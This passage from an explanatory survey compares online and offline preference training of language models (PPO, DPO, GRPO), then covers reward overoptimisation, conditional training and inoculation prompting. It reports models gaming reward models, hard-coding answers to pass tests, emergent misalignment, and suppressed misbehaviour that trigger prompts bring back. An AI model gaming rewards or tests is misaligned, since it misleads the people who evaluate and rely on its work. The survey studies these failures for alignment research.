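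PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The safety gain comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. DPO's safety score fell to 67.3 on that data and PPO's to 79.4. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was slightly lower than DPO's on average. PPO models were more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning.

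The team then compared reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. Picking the best of 16 samples improved the average score by 10.3 points with the larger model and 5.8 with the smaller one. This advantage mostly disappeared after PPO, where the larger reward model raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain came from the GSM8K mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

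PPO can also train on prompts that have no labelled responses. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose from 46% before preference training to 62%. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture did not help overall. In one run with Llama 3 8B, it lowered the average to 58.9, below the fine-tuned model's 61.3 and DPO's 64.1.

Both studies found that PPO can beat DPO when developers tune it well. The size of the advantage differs between them, probably because their tasks differ. In the programming experiments, PPO could use test cases to check every new program, which provided information missing from the stored preference labels. Ivison's reward models were trained only on the same preference pairs as DPO.

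### The same loss with old and new samples

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same squared IPO loss for offline and online training. The offline runs trained on stored pairs, and the online runs trained on pairs sampled from the current policy. They labelled the new pairs with a preference model trained on the stored ones, so both versions started from the same preference data. For evaluation, they used a separate "golden" preference model in place of human judgement.

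The Google DeepMind team compared policies at equal KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, so that a method could not score better merely by moving further from that model. On four datasets, online training usually gave better responses than offline training at the same divergence, and its peak performance was higher. The gap in peak performance was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for general chat and harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favoured offline training, since the team pooled offline results from many settings but used a single fixed configuration online.

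Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations:

| Proposed explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| Online samples cover a wider range of responses | Did not convincingly explain the gap |
| The stored responses are of poor quality | Did not convincingly explain the gap |
| The offline policy is worse at telling good responses from bad | It was better at this, yet wrote worse responses |
| The pairwise form of the loss causes the problem | The gap remained with other losses |
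| Larger policies would close the gap | The gap remained at larger sizes |

Changing the data to responses close to what the starting policy would write did help offline training. The experiments did not include the strongest models of the time, so the result about size covers only the range tested.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues extended the comparison to a stronger model and added GRPO in a 2025 experiment at Meta, reported in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Every run started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A program checked the mathematics answers, and an existing reward model scored the conversational responses. The copy of the model that generated responses received the latest weights every $s$ training steps. Online training has $s=1$, and offline training never refreshes the copy.

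| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

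Offline DPO achieved 44% to 56% of online DPO's improvement, depending on the test. It improved less because its training responses became outdated as the model changed. Those responses came from the starting model, and the same graders labelled the data for both methods, so neither text from another model nor weaker grading can explain the shortfall.

The choice of loss made much less difference. Online DPO and GRPO were within a point of each other on the two mathematics tests in the table, and each did better on some of the conversation tests. This is the clearest evidence that DPO's usual disadvantage comes from training offline rather than from its pairwise loss.

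Samples do not have to be completely fresh either. In mathematics, refreshing the generator every 100 steps ($s=100$) worked as well as refreshing it at every step. Refreshing less often let many machines generate responses in parallel without waiting for each update. In conversation, $s=100$ was too unstable with the team's settings. Training also went through all 1,000 prompts every 32 steps, so a longer interval would have meant repeating old responses.

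Frequent sampling caused problems that offline training largely avoided. In mathematics, answers could suddenly become very short and less accurate if the reference model stayed fixed while the policy changed. The policies' next-token distributions also became much less varied. In conversation, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so the team chose checkpoints by a score that corrected for length. Adding the language-model loss on preferred responses did not help, because those responses lost little probability in these runs.

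### When stored pairs work better

New samples are not always an improvement. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with two rounds of DPO. In each round, the pairs came either from UltraFeedback or from the model itself, and the same preference model labelled both kinds. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
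|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| New | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored | Stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored | New | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| New | Stored | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| New | New | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

Llama 3, which Meta had already tuned thoroughly, improved more with its own samples than with stored pairs in both rounds. Zephyr, which had only had ordinary fine-tuning, improved more with stored pairs in the first round. Its own samples became far more useful after that, and it did best when trained on stored pairs followed by new ones. Phi-2 did slightly better with stored pairs throughout, but its scores are too low for the differences to mean much.

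Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. A model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality examples to refine its own behaviour. They also propose a test for which stage a model has reached, based on whether the stored text or the model's own text better approximates an ideal distribution.

A weak model might need stored text because it may rarely produce the best kind of answer itself. If it does so with probability 0.001, a group of eight samples contains such an answer less than 1% of the time, whereas a dataset can include one in every pair. Once training has raised the probability to 0.2, 83% of groups contain at least one, and the model can learn from comparing its own attempts.

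The quality of the stored answers may matter less than this calculation suggests. Ivison's team trained Tülu 2 on three subsets of UltraFeedback, with responses from strong, middling and weak models, and the average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. These results agree with Tang's finding that poor stored responses do not explain the gap, and with Sun's emphasis on variety in the early stage. However, Sun's evidence in the table covers only two rounds and one conversation benchmark, and the boundary between the stages probably depends on the task.

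### Research agents trained offline

Sampling uses the most resources when a model has to act in the world to complete a response, as when a deep research agent searches the web and reads pages over many steps before it answers. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent without online reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful research sessions. This model then produced several sessions per task, another model scored them, and the team made about 21,000 preference pairs from the best and worst sessions.

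DPO improved the fine-tuned agent on all six benchmarks, by between 1.0 and 3.9 percentage points. The table compares it with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size that had online reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, fine-tuned | OffSeeker, with DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6% | 51.5% | 47.6% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2% | 26.6% | 31.8% |
| BrowseComp | 10.6% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
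| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7% | 13.8% | 12.4% |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0% | 49.0% | 53.0% |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0% | 61.7% | 58.0% |

OffSeeker and WebExplorer each lead on three of the six benchmarks. This result shows that offline training can produce a competitive small research agent, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because the two teams used different training data. Even before DPO, OffSeeker matched or beat WebExplorer on two of the benchmarks, which suggests that its strength comes mainly from the fine-tuning data.

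Comparing the same agent before and after online reinforcement learning is more informative, and shows that the gains from this expensive stage vary widely. Published scores for the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 rose from 28.3% to 44.1% on BrowseComp-ZH and from 66.0% to 74.1% on GAIA, much larger gains than those from OffSeeker's DPO stage. But DeepDive-9B's score fell from 15.7% to 15.1% on BrowseComp-ZH after reinforcement learning and rose only 0.7 points on BrowseComp.

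Zhou and colleagues ran a pilot with GRPO in which 50 training steps cost about $350 in search fees and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimate search fees of more than $2,918 for training WebExplorer and more than $4,300 for DeepDive.

OffSeeker's own cost is listed as zero, which leaves out the searches needed to build its dataset. If each of the 33,000 sessions used the roughly 11 tool calls that their tasks typically require, and all were searches at the same price, the fees would total roughly $370. The discarded sessions and the proprietary models that produced them would add to that. The saving comes from the fact that anyone can reuse the dataset, while each new GRPO run requires new paid searches.

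### Why the two routes should tie

The measured advantage of online training is puzzling when its reward model is trained on the same preference pairs as DPO. If the reward model can represent exactly the implicit rewards of the policies that the network can express, RLHF and DPO should end at the same policy. New samples add no human judgements, because the reward model scores them using what it learned from the original pairs, and it may lose some of that information.

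This argument fails when a checker has access to the right answer, because every sample it grades supplies new information. That makes the online advantage in mathematics and programming easy to explain. The advantage is harder to explain for summaries and conversation graded by a learned reward model, as in Tang's experiments.

### Coverage

Yuda Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the gap by how well the stored responses cover what a policy might write. If $\mu$ is the distribution of the stored responses, one measure of coverage is

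$$C=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\max_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

where a lower value is better. For offline methods such as DPO, the set $\Pi$ has to include every policy. Online reinforcement learning needs coverage only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because its penalty also restrains responses outside the data.

In the running example, suppose the stored pairs come from the reference model, which again gives the rare response D a probability of 0.001. If a policy always answers D, $C$ is 1,000. The reward-tilted target at beta = 1 is 0.32 nats from the reference model. Any policy within that distance gives D a probability of at most 0.09, so $C$ is at most 90. Limiting the policy to this distance would keep the damage small even if the reward model wrongly gave D a very high reward.

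Xu's team saw the same weakness in a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes about unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty reduced their effect on the policy. Song's group proposed a hybrid that trains on stored pairs with DPO and uses unlabelled samples only for the KL penalty. It did better than DPO alone, which suggests that part of the benefit of sampling comes from the KL penalty and requires no new rewards.

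Coverage does not fully explain the gap. Tang's team found that a wider range of responses could not account for it, and Lanchantin's offline runs fell behind even though the responses came from the starting model. These results fit a narrower version of the coverage explanation, in which the data must cover the responses the policy moves toward during training as well as those it produced at the start.

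### Judging and generating

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) start from the theoretical result that reinforcement learning and DPO should perform equally well, and look for the assumption that fails. Of the explanations they consider, they find most support for the idea that, on many tasks, a rule for recognising good answers is simpler than a policy for producing them. The reward model can then learn this rule from limited preference data, and reinforcement learning searches only among policies that are good according to simple rules. DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly from the preference pairs.

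When each prompt asks for a factor of a different large number, one division is enough to check an answer, whatever the number. A reward model that learned this check from 100 labelled prompts could grade answers to thousands of others. DPO on the same 100 prompts would make their correct factors more likely, but would teach the model little about how to factor other numbers.

When Swamy's team asked for summaries of only two words, generating a summary was hardly more complicated than judging one, and online training lost its advantage. The theory predicts this result, but such short summaries also remove other difficulties of long text.

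Ivison's results with GSM8K prompts also fit the explanation. Sampling helps only to the extent that the reward model generalizes to new cases. The larger reward models could score answers to these prompts reliably, and the policy improved greatly. The weakest reward model made the policy worse when the prompts differed from its training data.

Tang found that offline policies classified stored pairs better than online policies but wrote worse responses, so accuracy on stored pairs does not seem to be the deciding factor. Response quality probably depends on how well the judge distinguishes among the responses that the current policy produces, which accuracy on a fixed dataset does not measure.

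The explanations are compatible. Coverage concerns responses that the data provide no information about, and the gap between judging and generating concerns how far a learned rule generalizes beyond the data. Neither is needed to explain why new samples help when a reliable checker is available. No single experiment has yet measured how much each of the three effects contributes in a large model.

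### What training makes a model forget

Training on one task can damage a model's existing abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning at equal performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task.

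The running example suggests why. If B and C are both correct, a policy that learns from its own correct samples can reach probabilities of 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, with a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. If all the stored demonstrations are C, fine-tuning on them produces a policy that always answers C, with a divergence of 1.61 nats. Both policies always answer correctly, but the second has changed more than the task required.

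The same study separated the effect of the samples' source from that of using bad examples. A simple on-policy method that learned only from successes caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which learns from stored good and bad responses, behaved more like supervised fine-tuning. Sampling from the model again mattered more than the form of the loss.

Online training can still seriously damage an ability that its reward doesn't measure. In Lanchantin's experiments, online DPO on conversations alone lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on conversations and mathematics together, with a reward for each, gave 57.3%, close to the 58.7% from training on mathematics alone. It also produced higher conversation scores than training on conversations alone.

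### The place of preference training in current recipes

Developers often use both approaches. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning with rewards that include automatic checks. The preferred responses for DPO came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the dispreferred ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. Reinforcement learning improved both the fine-tuned model and the DPO model, and the DPO model was the better starting point. This order resembles Sun's best sequence for Zephyr, which used stored pairs before new samples.

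Other developers arrange the stages differently. In 2025, Meta described post-training Llama 4 with light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO to correct remaining problems in response quality. Alibaba's recipe for its large Qwen3 models, published the same year, has two reinforcement-learning stages and no separate DPO stage. A preference stage is therefore common but optional, and none of these reports shows that its order of stages would be best for another model.

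Exact comparisons of compute are scarce. Ivison and colleagues note that PPO needs significantly more compute than DPO but did not measure the difference, and Tang's team compared methods by KL divergence instead of compute. Lanchantin's runs used 32 H200 GPUs for training and another 8 to generate responses (16 when the tasks were combined). DPO used less memory than GRPO in these runs because each update used two responses per prompt instead of the whole group. But online DPO still has to generate and score enough responses to find a good pair, so it saves less on generation than on the update.

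The online stage can also take weeks. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3.1, a later version of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, by continuing reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, or about 4,700 processor-days. An offline DPO stage ends after a few passes through a fixed set of pairs, so developers can more easily repeat it with different data. That may be the best use of the compute it saves, because the choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm in Ivison's experiments.

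## Behaviour when the reward is wrong or misused

A toxicity classifier can miss an insult, and a rater can prefer a confident mistake to an honest "I don't know". A model trained on these imperfect ratings usually improves at first, because most of them are right. With too much training, the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its labels and optimised against the proxies, either with reinforcement learning or by drawing $n$ responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. With both methods, the gold score followed a regular curve whose coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy.

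### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is prone to overoptimization even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and the margin loss of SLiC-HF at seven values of beta. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

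With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. When beta was low, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data, before the model had seen any pair twice. The win rates fit the curve that Gao's team had found for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, chosen only for illustration, $R$ peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats and returns to its starting value at 55 nats.

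The smallest model drifted furthest and overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO. A length penalty did not prevent the decline, so the decline was not due only to long answers.

Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy in ranking pairs predicted the win rate. The probability of preferred responses fell while quality was still improving. Rafailov and colleagues explain that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble the reference model's own samples, and almost any movement away from that model makes them less likely on average. Because these training statistics don't show when to stop, developers have to judge new samples from the model.

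The cause also differs from that in RLHF, where the policy learns to produce text that the reward model overrates. A direct loss leaves the probability of responses outside the data largely unconstrained, and in a toy problem with a single preference pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to such responses.

These experiments used models that are small by current standards, and later evidence is mixed. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* found no consistent sign of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) after DPO with a single reward model. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge changed little, and truthfulness did not fall systematically. Such tests can detect lost abilities, but they may miss answers that exploit the reward model's flaws.

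In 2026 researchers were still looking for versions of DPO guaranteed to avoid over-optimization, as in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026). *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative offline training, which keeps the model close to its reference, amplifies reward hacking in later online training. If so, using a high beta in DPO would not protect against reward hacking once reinforcement learning begins.

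### Lower judge scores at the same accuracy

Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy received lower judge scores than GRPO at similar accuracy, and they inferred that it did less reward hacking. Both methods reached their peak accuracy in mathematics within 30 online steps. Scores from the judge, GPT-5-nano, rose sharply for both at first, but GRPO's later became higher.

The result is suggestive, but GRPO scored higher with no visible loss of quality. The scores covered more than correctness, so GRPO's answers may just have been clearer. Access to the reference answers made GPT-5-nano harder to exploit than an ordinary judge, and the experiment used only one model and simulated feedback.

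A policy can also exploit written comments, as it did when its answers became shorter after comments praised brevity. A more convincing test would give both methods a grader with a known flaw and measure how often each exploits it at the same distance from the starting model. Tayal and colleagues note that methods based on written feedback still lack formal guarantees.

### The case for a conditioned predictor

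In a 2023 blog post about their pretraining study, Korbak and colleagues argued that conditional training is less likely than reinforcement learning to cause serious failures in more capable systems. They presented their broader conclusions as hypotheses. The argument has three main premises: the model remains a predictor of human text, training does not push it towards extreme ways of earning reward, and the label indicates what the model is predicting.

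Conditional training keeps the ordinary prediction loss, but it can have the same optimum as KL-penalised reinforcement learning, and a policy that reached that optimum would also be a conditioned predictor. Korbak's team accept that RLHF can be viewed as conditioning, but object that it is much less clear what the model is conditioned on. Even with a shared optimum, the two kinds of training may produce quite different models when runs omit the KL penalty or stop far from the optimum.

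Remaining a predictor does not guarantee safety either. The post acknowledges that a highly capable predictor could simulate a malicious agent, and the hope is that suitable prompts would restrict it to simulating well-meaning ones. The post adds that catastrophic outcomes are very unlikely under the distribution of human text, which should keep the model predictable as long as prompts stay close to the pretraining data.

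### How far a label can move the model

The premise about extremes has a precise form. Since $p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$ cannot exceed 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\mid x,\text{good}) \le \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{p(\text{good}\mid x)}.$$

If a fifth of responses are good, ideal conditioning makes no response more than five times as likely as it was before. Korbak and colleagues compare this to quantilisation, choosing at random among, say, the best 5% of options instead of always taking the best one. Quantilisation creates no incentive to search for anything better than "good enough".

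The running example can show how much the limit helps if we add a response D that fools the rater. D has a rating of 10 but a true value of 0. Its reference probability is 0.001, which we subtract from A's.

| Method | Probability of D | Mean rating | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Conditioning on a rating of at least 1 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Best of 16 samples | 0.016 | 2.10 | 1.94 |
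| Best of 1,000 samples | 0.63 | 7.06 | 0.74 |
| KL-penalised reinforcement learning, beta = 1 | 0.89 | 9.03 | 0.15 |
| Conditioning on a rating of 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Conditioning on a modest threshold hardly increases D's probability, while reinforcement learning on the raw ratings chooses D most of the time. The protection comes from the threshold rather than from conditioning itself, because reinforcement learning with the thresholded label as its reward would have the same target. Conditioning on the highest rating gives the worst result in the table, because only the response that fools the rater ever gets a 10.

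*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a similar problem when people use a predictive model to write plans for reducing the risk from AI. Asking for plans that reduce the risk further means conditioning on something less likely, which makes the model's predictions more dangerous. By the bound above, conditioning on a label that covers 5% of the text can make a rare behaviour at most 20 times as likely, but conditioning on a rating that one text in a million receives can make it up to a million times as likely.

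The limit also applies to good behaviour. If the reference model gives an excellent answer once in a million attempts, conditioning on the 5% label can raise that rate to at most once in 50,000. Korbak's team expected conditional pretraining to be less sample-efficient than RLHF at producing assistants, and suggested using it to reduce the amount of RLHF needed.

The post also argues that conditional training is purely offline, so the model cannot influence its own training data. Filtering and offline DPO share this advantage, but any method loses it when developers train on new samples from the model. Suppose we keep the top-rated fifth of the samples in each round and train on them. D's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.005, 0.025, 0.125, 0.625 and finally 1. The mean true value rises to 1.99 after one round, then falls to 1.95, 1.75, 0.75 and 0, while the mean rating rises to 10. Each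 round selects only mildly, but together the rounds overoptimise as badly as conditioning on the top rating. Repeated sampling also made Quark and the feedback-conditional policy competitive with reinforcement learning, so the most effective versions of conditioning lose much of the protection of offline training.

### What the label stands for

A conditional model is easier to audit than one whose goal we have to infer from its behaviour, because its control tokens have known definitions.

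The definition covers only what the rating measures, though, so a sentence rated highly for politeness can still be false. The noisy-rating example also showed that a top rating may indicate luck instead of quality. The rest of the prompt also affects what the model predicts. In the red-teaming tests, a list of email addresses in the prompt made the conditional model reveal personal information despite its "good" token.

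Korbak and colleagues also suggest that predicting the next token of labelled text may make long-term goals and deception less likely, because the objective is simple and short-sighted. Their experiments with 124-million-parameter models did not test this. Until someone does, the best-supported part of the safety argument is that a single round of offline conditioning can change behaviour only by a limited amount, provided the requested rating is common.

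### Misusing the "bad" label

Users can ask for bad text by using the "bad" label. When a commenter on the post asked about the "bad" token, the researchers replied that the models tended to write toxic text with it, but that the text was not always bad, since most sentences under that label were ordinary. They had not systematically compared the models' abilities under the two tokens.

The commenter suggested deleting the "bad" token from the vocabulary and the model's parameters before release. Anyone who wanted the token would then have to rediscover its embedding, the vector that represents it inside the network. The researchers replied that one could even block the whole corresponding direction in the model's activations. When asked how, they said subtracting the embedding might sometimes work. They reported no test of either idea.

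Deleting the "bad" token's embedding would stop casual misuse, but the shared parameters would still encode how to write bad text. Someone with access to the weights could train a new embedding on a few toxic examples, or might only need a toxic prompt. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add the "good" token itself and refuse the "bad" one, so the "bad" token is mainly a problem for models with public weights.

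The commenter also proposed replacing half of the text under the "bad" label with random noise, to make that mode useless. Another reader objected that this would probably damage the "good" mode too.

When the condition is an ordinary sentence, there is no single token to delete. Luo's model gave much worse answers when the prompt described an incoherent answer, and people can phrase that request in countless ways. Tayal and colleagues warn more generally that when an agent acts on written feedback, an attacker who controls the feedback can manipulate the agent's behaviour.

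### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, which two research groups introduced in 2025, also labels bad training data, but with an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. Suppose a set of programming solutions passes the visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. The developer adds an instruction to each prompt asking for code that works only on that test, then fine-tunes the model as usual. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is used.

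The loss is the same as in conditional training, except that an instruction replaces the control token. The instruction already makes the fault more likely, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it as a general habit. For example, if an unwanted token has a probability of 0.01, a gradient step raises its logit in proportion to 0.99. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.9, the step raises the logit in proportion to only 0.1.

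Unlike conditional training, inoculation may include no text labelled as good. If every example is bad and carries the instruction, the loss has no term for prompts without the instruction. The model's behaviour on such prompts then depends on its earlier training and on how it generalises, much as it does when the model is given a rating that never occurred in its training data.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested the idea on harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, adding the instruction only to the Spanish examples made the model reliably answer in French.

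They then studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced this effect on three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

The content of the instruction matters, since a similar prompt that mentioned programming but no fault did not help. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same procedure had a weaker effect with a character who writes in capitals. These results support the explanation that the instruction works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising.

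In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained an untuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model entirely on hard-coded solutions. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, it wrote correct programs more often and cheated less than the original model. It could still learn syntax and instruction-following from the bad solutions, much as a model in conditional training learns from text labelled "bad". The method also made models rely less on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agree less with users' wrong answers, and write less toxic replies to Reddit posts.

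Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before training. Across four of their tests, the correlation between this strength and the instruction's benefit ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The rule failed for the untuned Qwen model, where none of the instructions produced cheating before training. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if..." made the prompt much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions asking for harmful behaviour often failed to produce it, possibly because the models refused. Asking the models to play a villainous adviser worked better.

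Both 2025 papers studied only supervised fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites a 2025 report that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning at Anthropic, which had begun to use it in training.

### When the suppressed behaviour returns

Inoculation ties the unwanted behaviour to a context, and a similar context can bring it back. Tan and colleagues found that various system prompts could still make their inoculated models misbehave, including a coding-related prompt not used in training. *Conditional misalignment* warns that ordinary safety tests may miss such behaviour if they contain no cues from the training data, and that a tester who has not seen the data is unlikely to guess those cues. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1% when the exact training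 instruction was restored.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) inoculates with a new token that marks a quarantined environment, which is similar to using the "bad" label. With the default prompt, the misalignment score was 0.21 on questions like those in training and 0.17 on others. A quarantine cue raised these scores to 0.51 and 0.37, and prompts about a sandbox or a simulation raised them by less. Prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the token with an English synonym often had the same effect, so deleting the token would not remove every way to trigger the behaviour.

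*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in Qwen2.5 models, a prompt brought back more of the suppressed behaviour if the internal state it produced was closer to the one produced by the training instruction. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence covers two behaviours and is only correlational, but a developer who knows the training instruction could use this similarity to choose prompts for testing.

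Researchers have proposed two ways to narrow the trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) keeps the instruction on examples that contain the unwanted behaviour and gives clean examples neutral, unrelated or negated prompts. The clean examples teach the model how to behave outside the inoculated context, much as examples marked with the "good" token do in conditional training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds a stage after inoculation that trains the model to give its normal answers even when the instruction is present. This extra training targets the behaviour itself, whereas leaving out the instruction only avoids one trigger for it.
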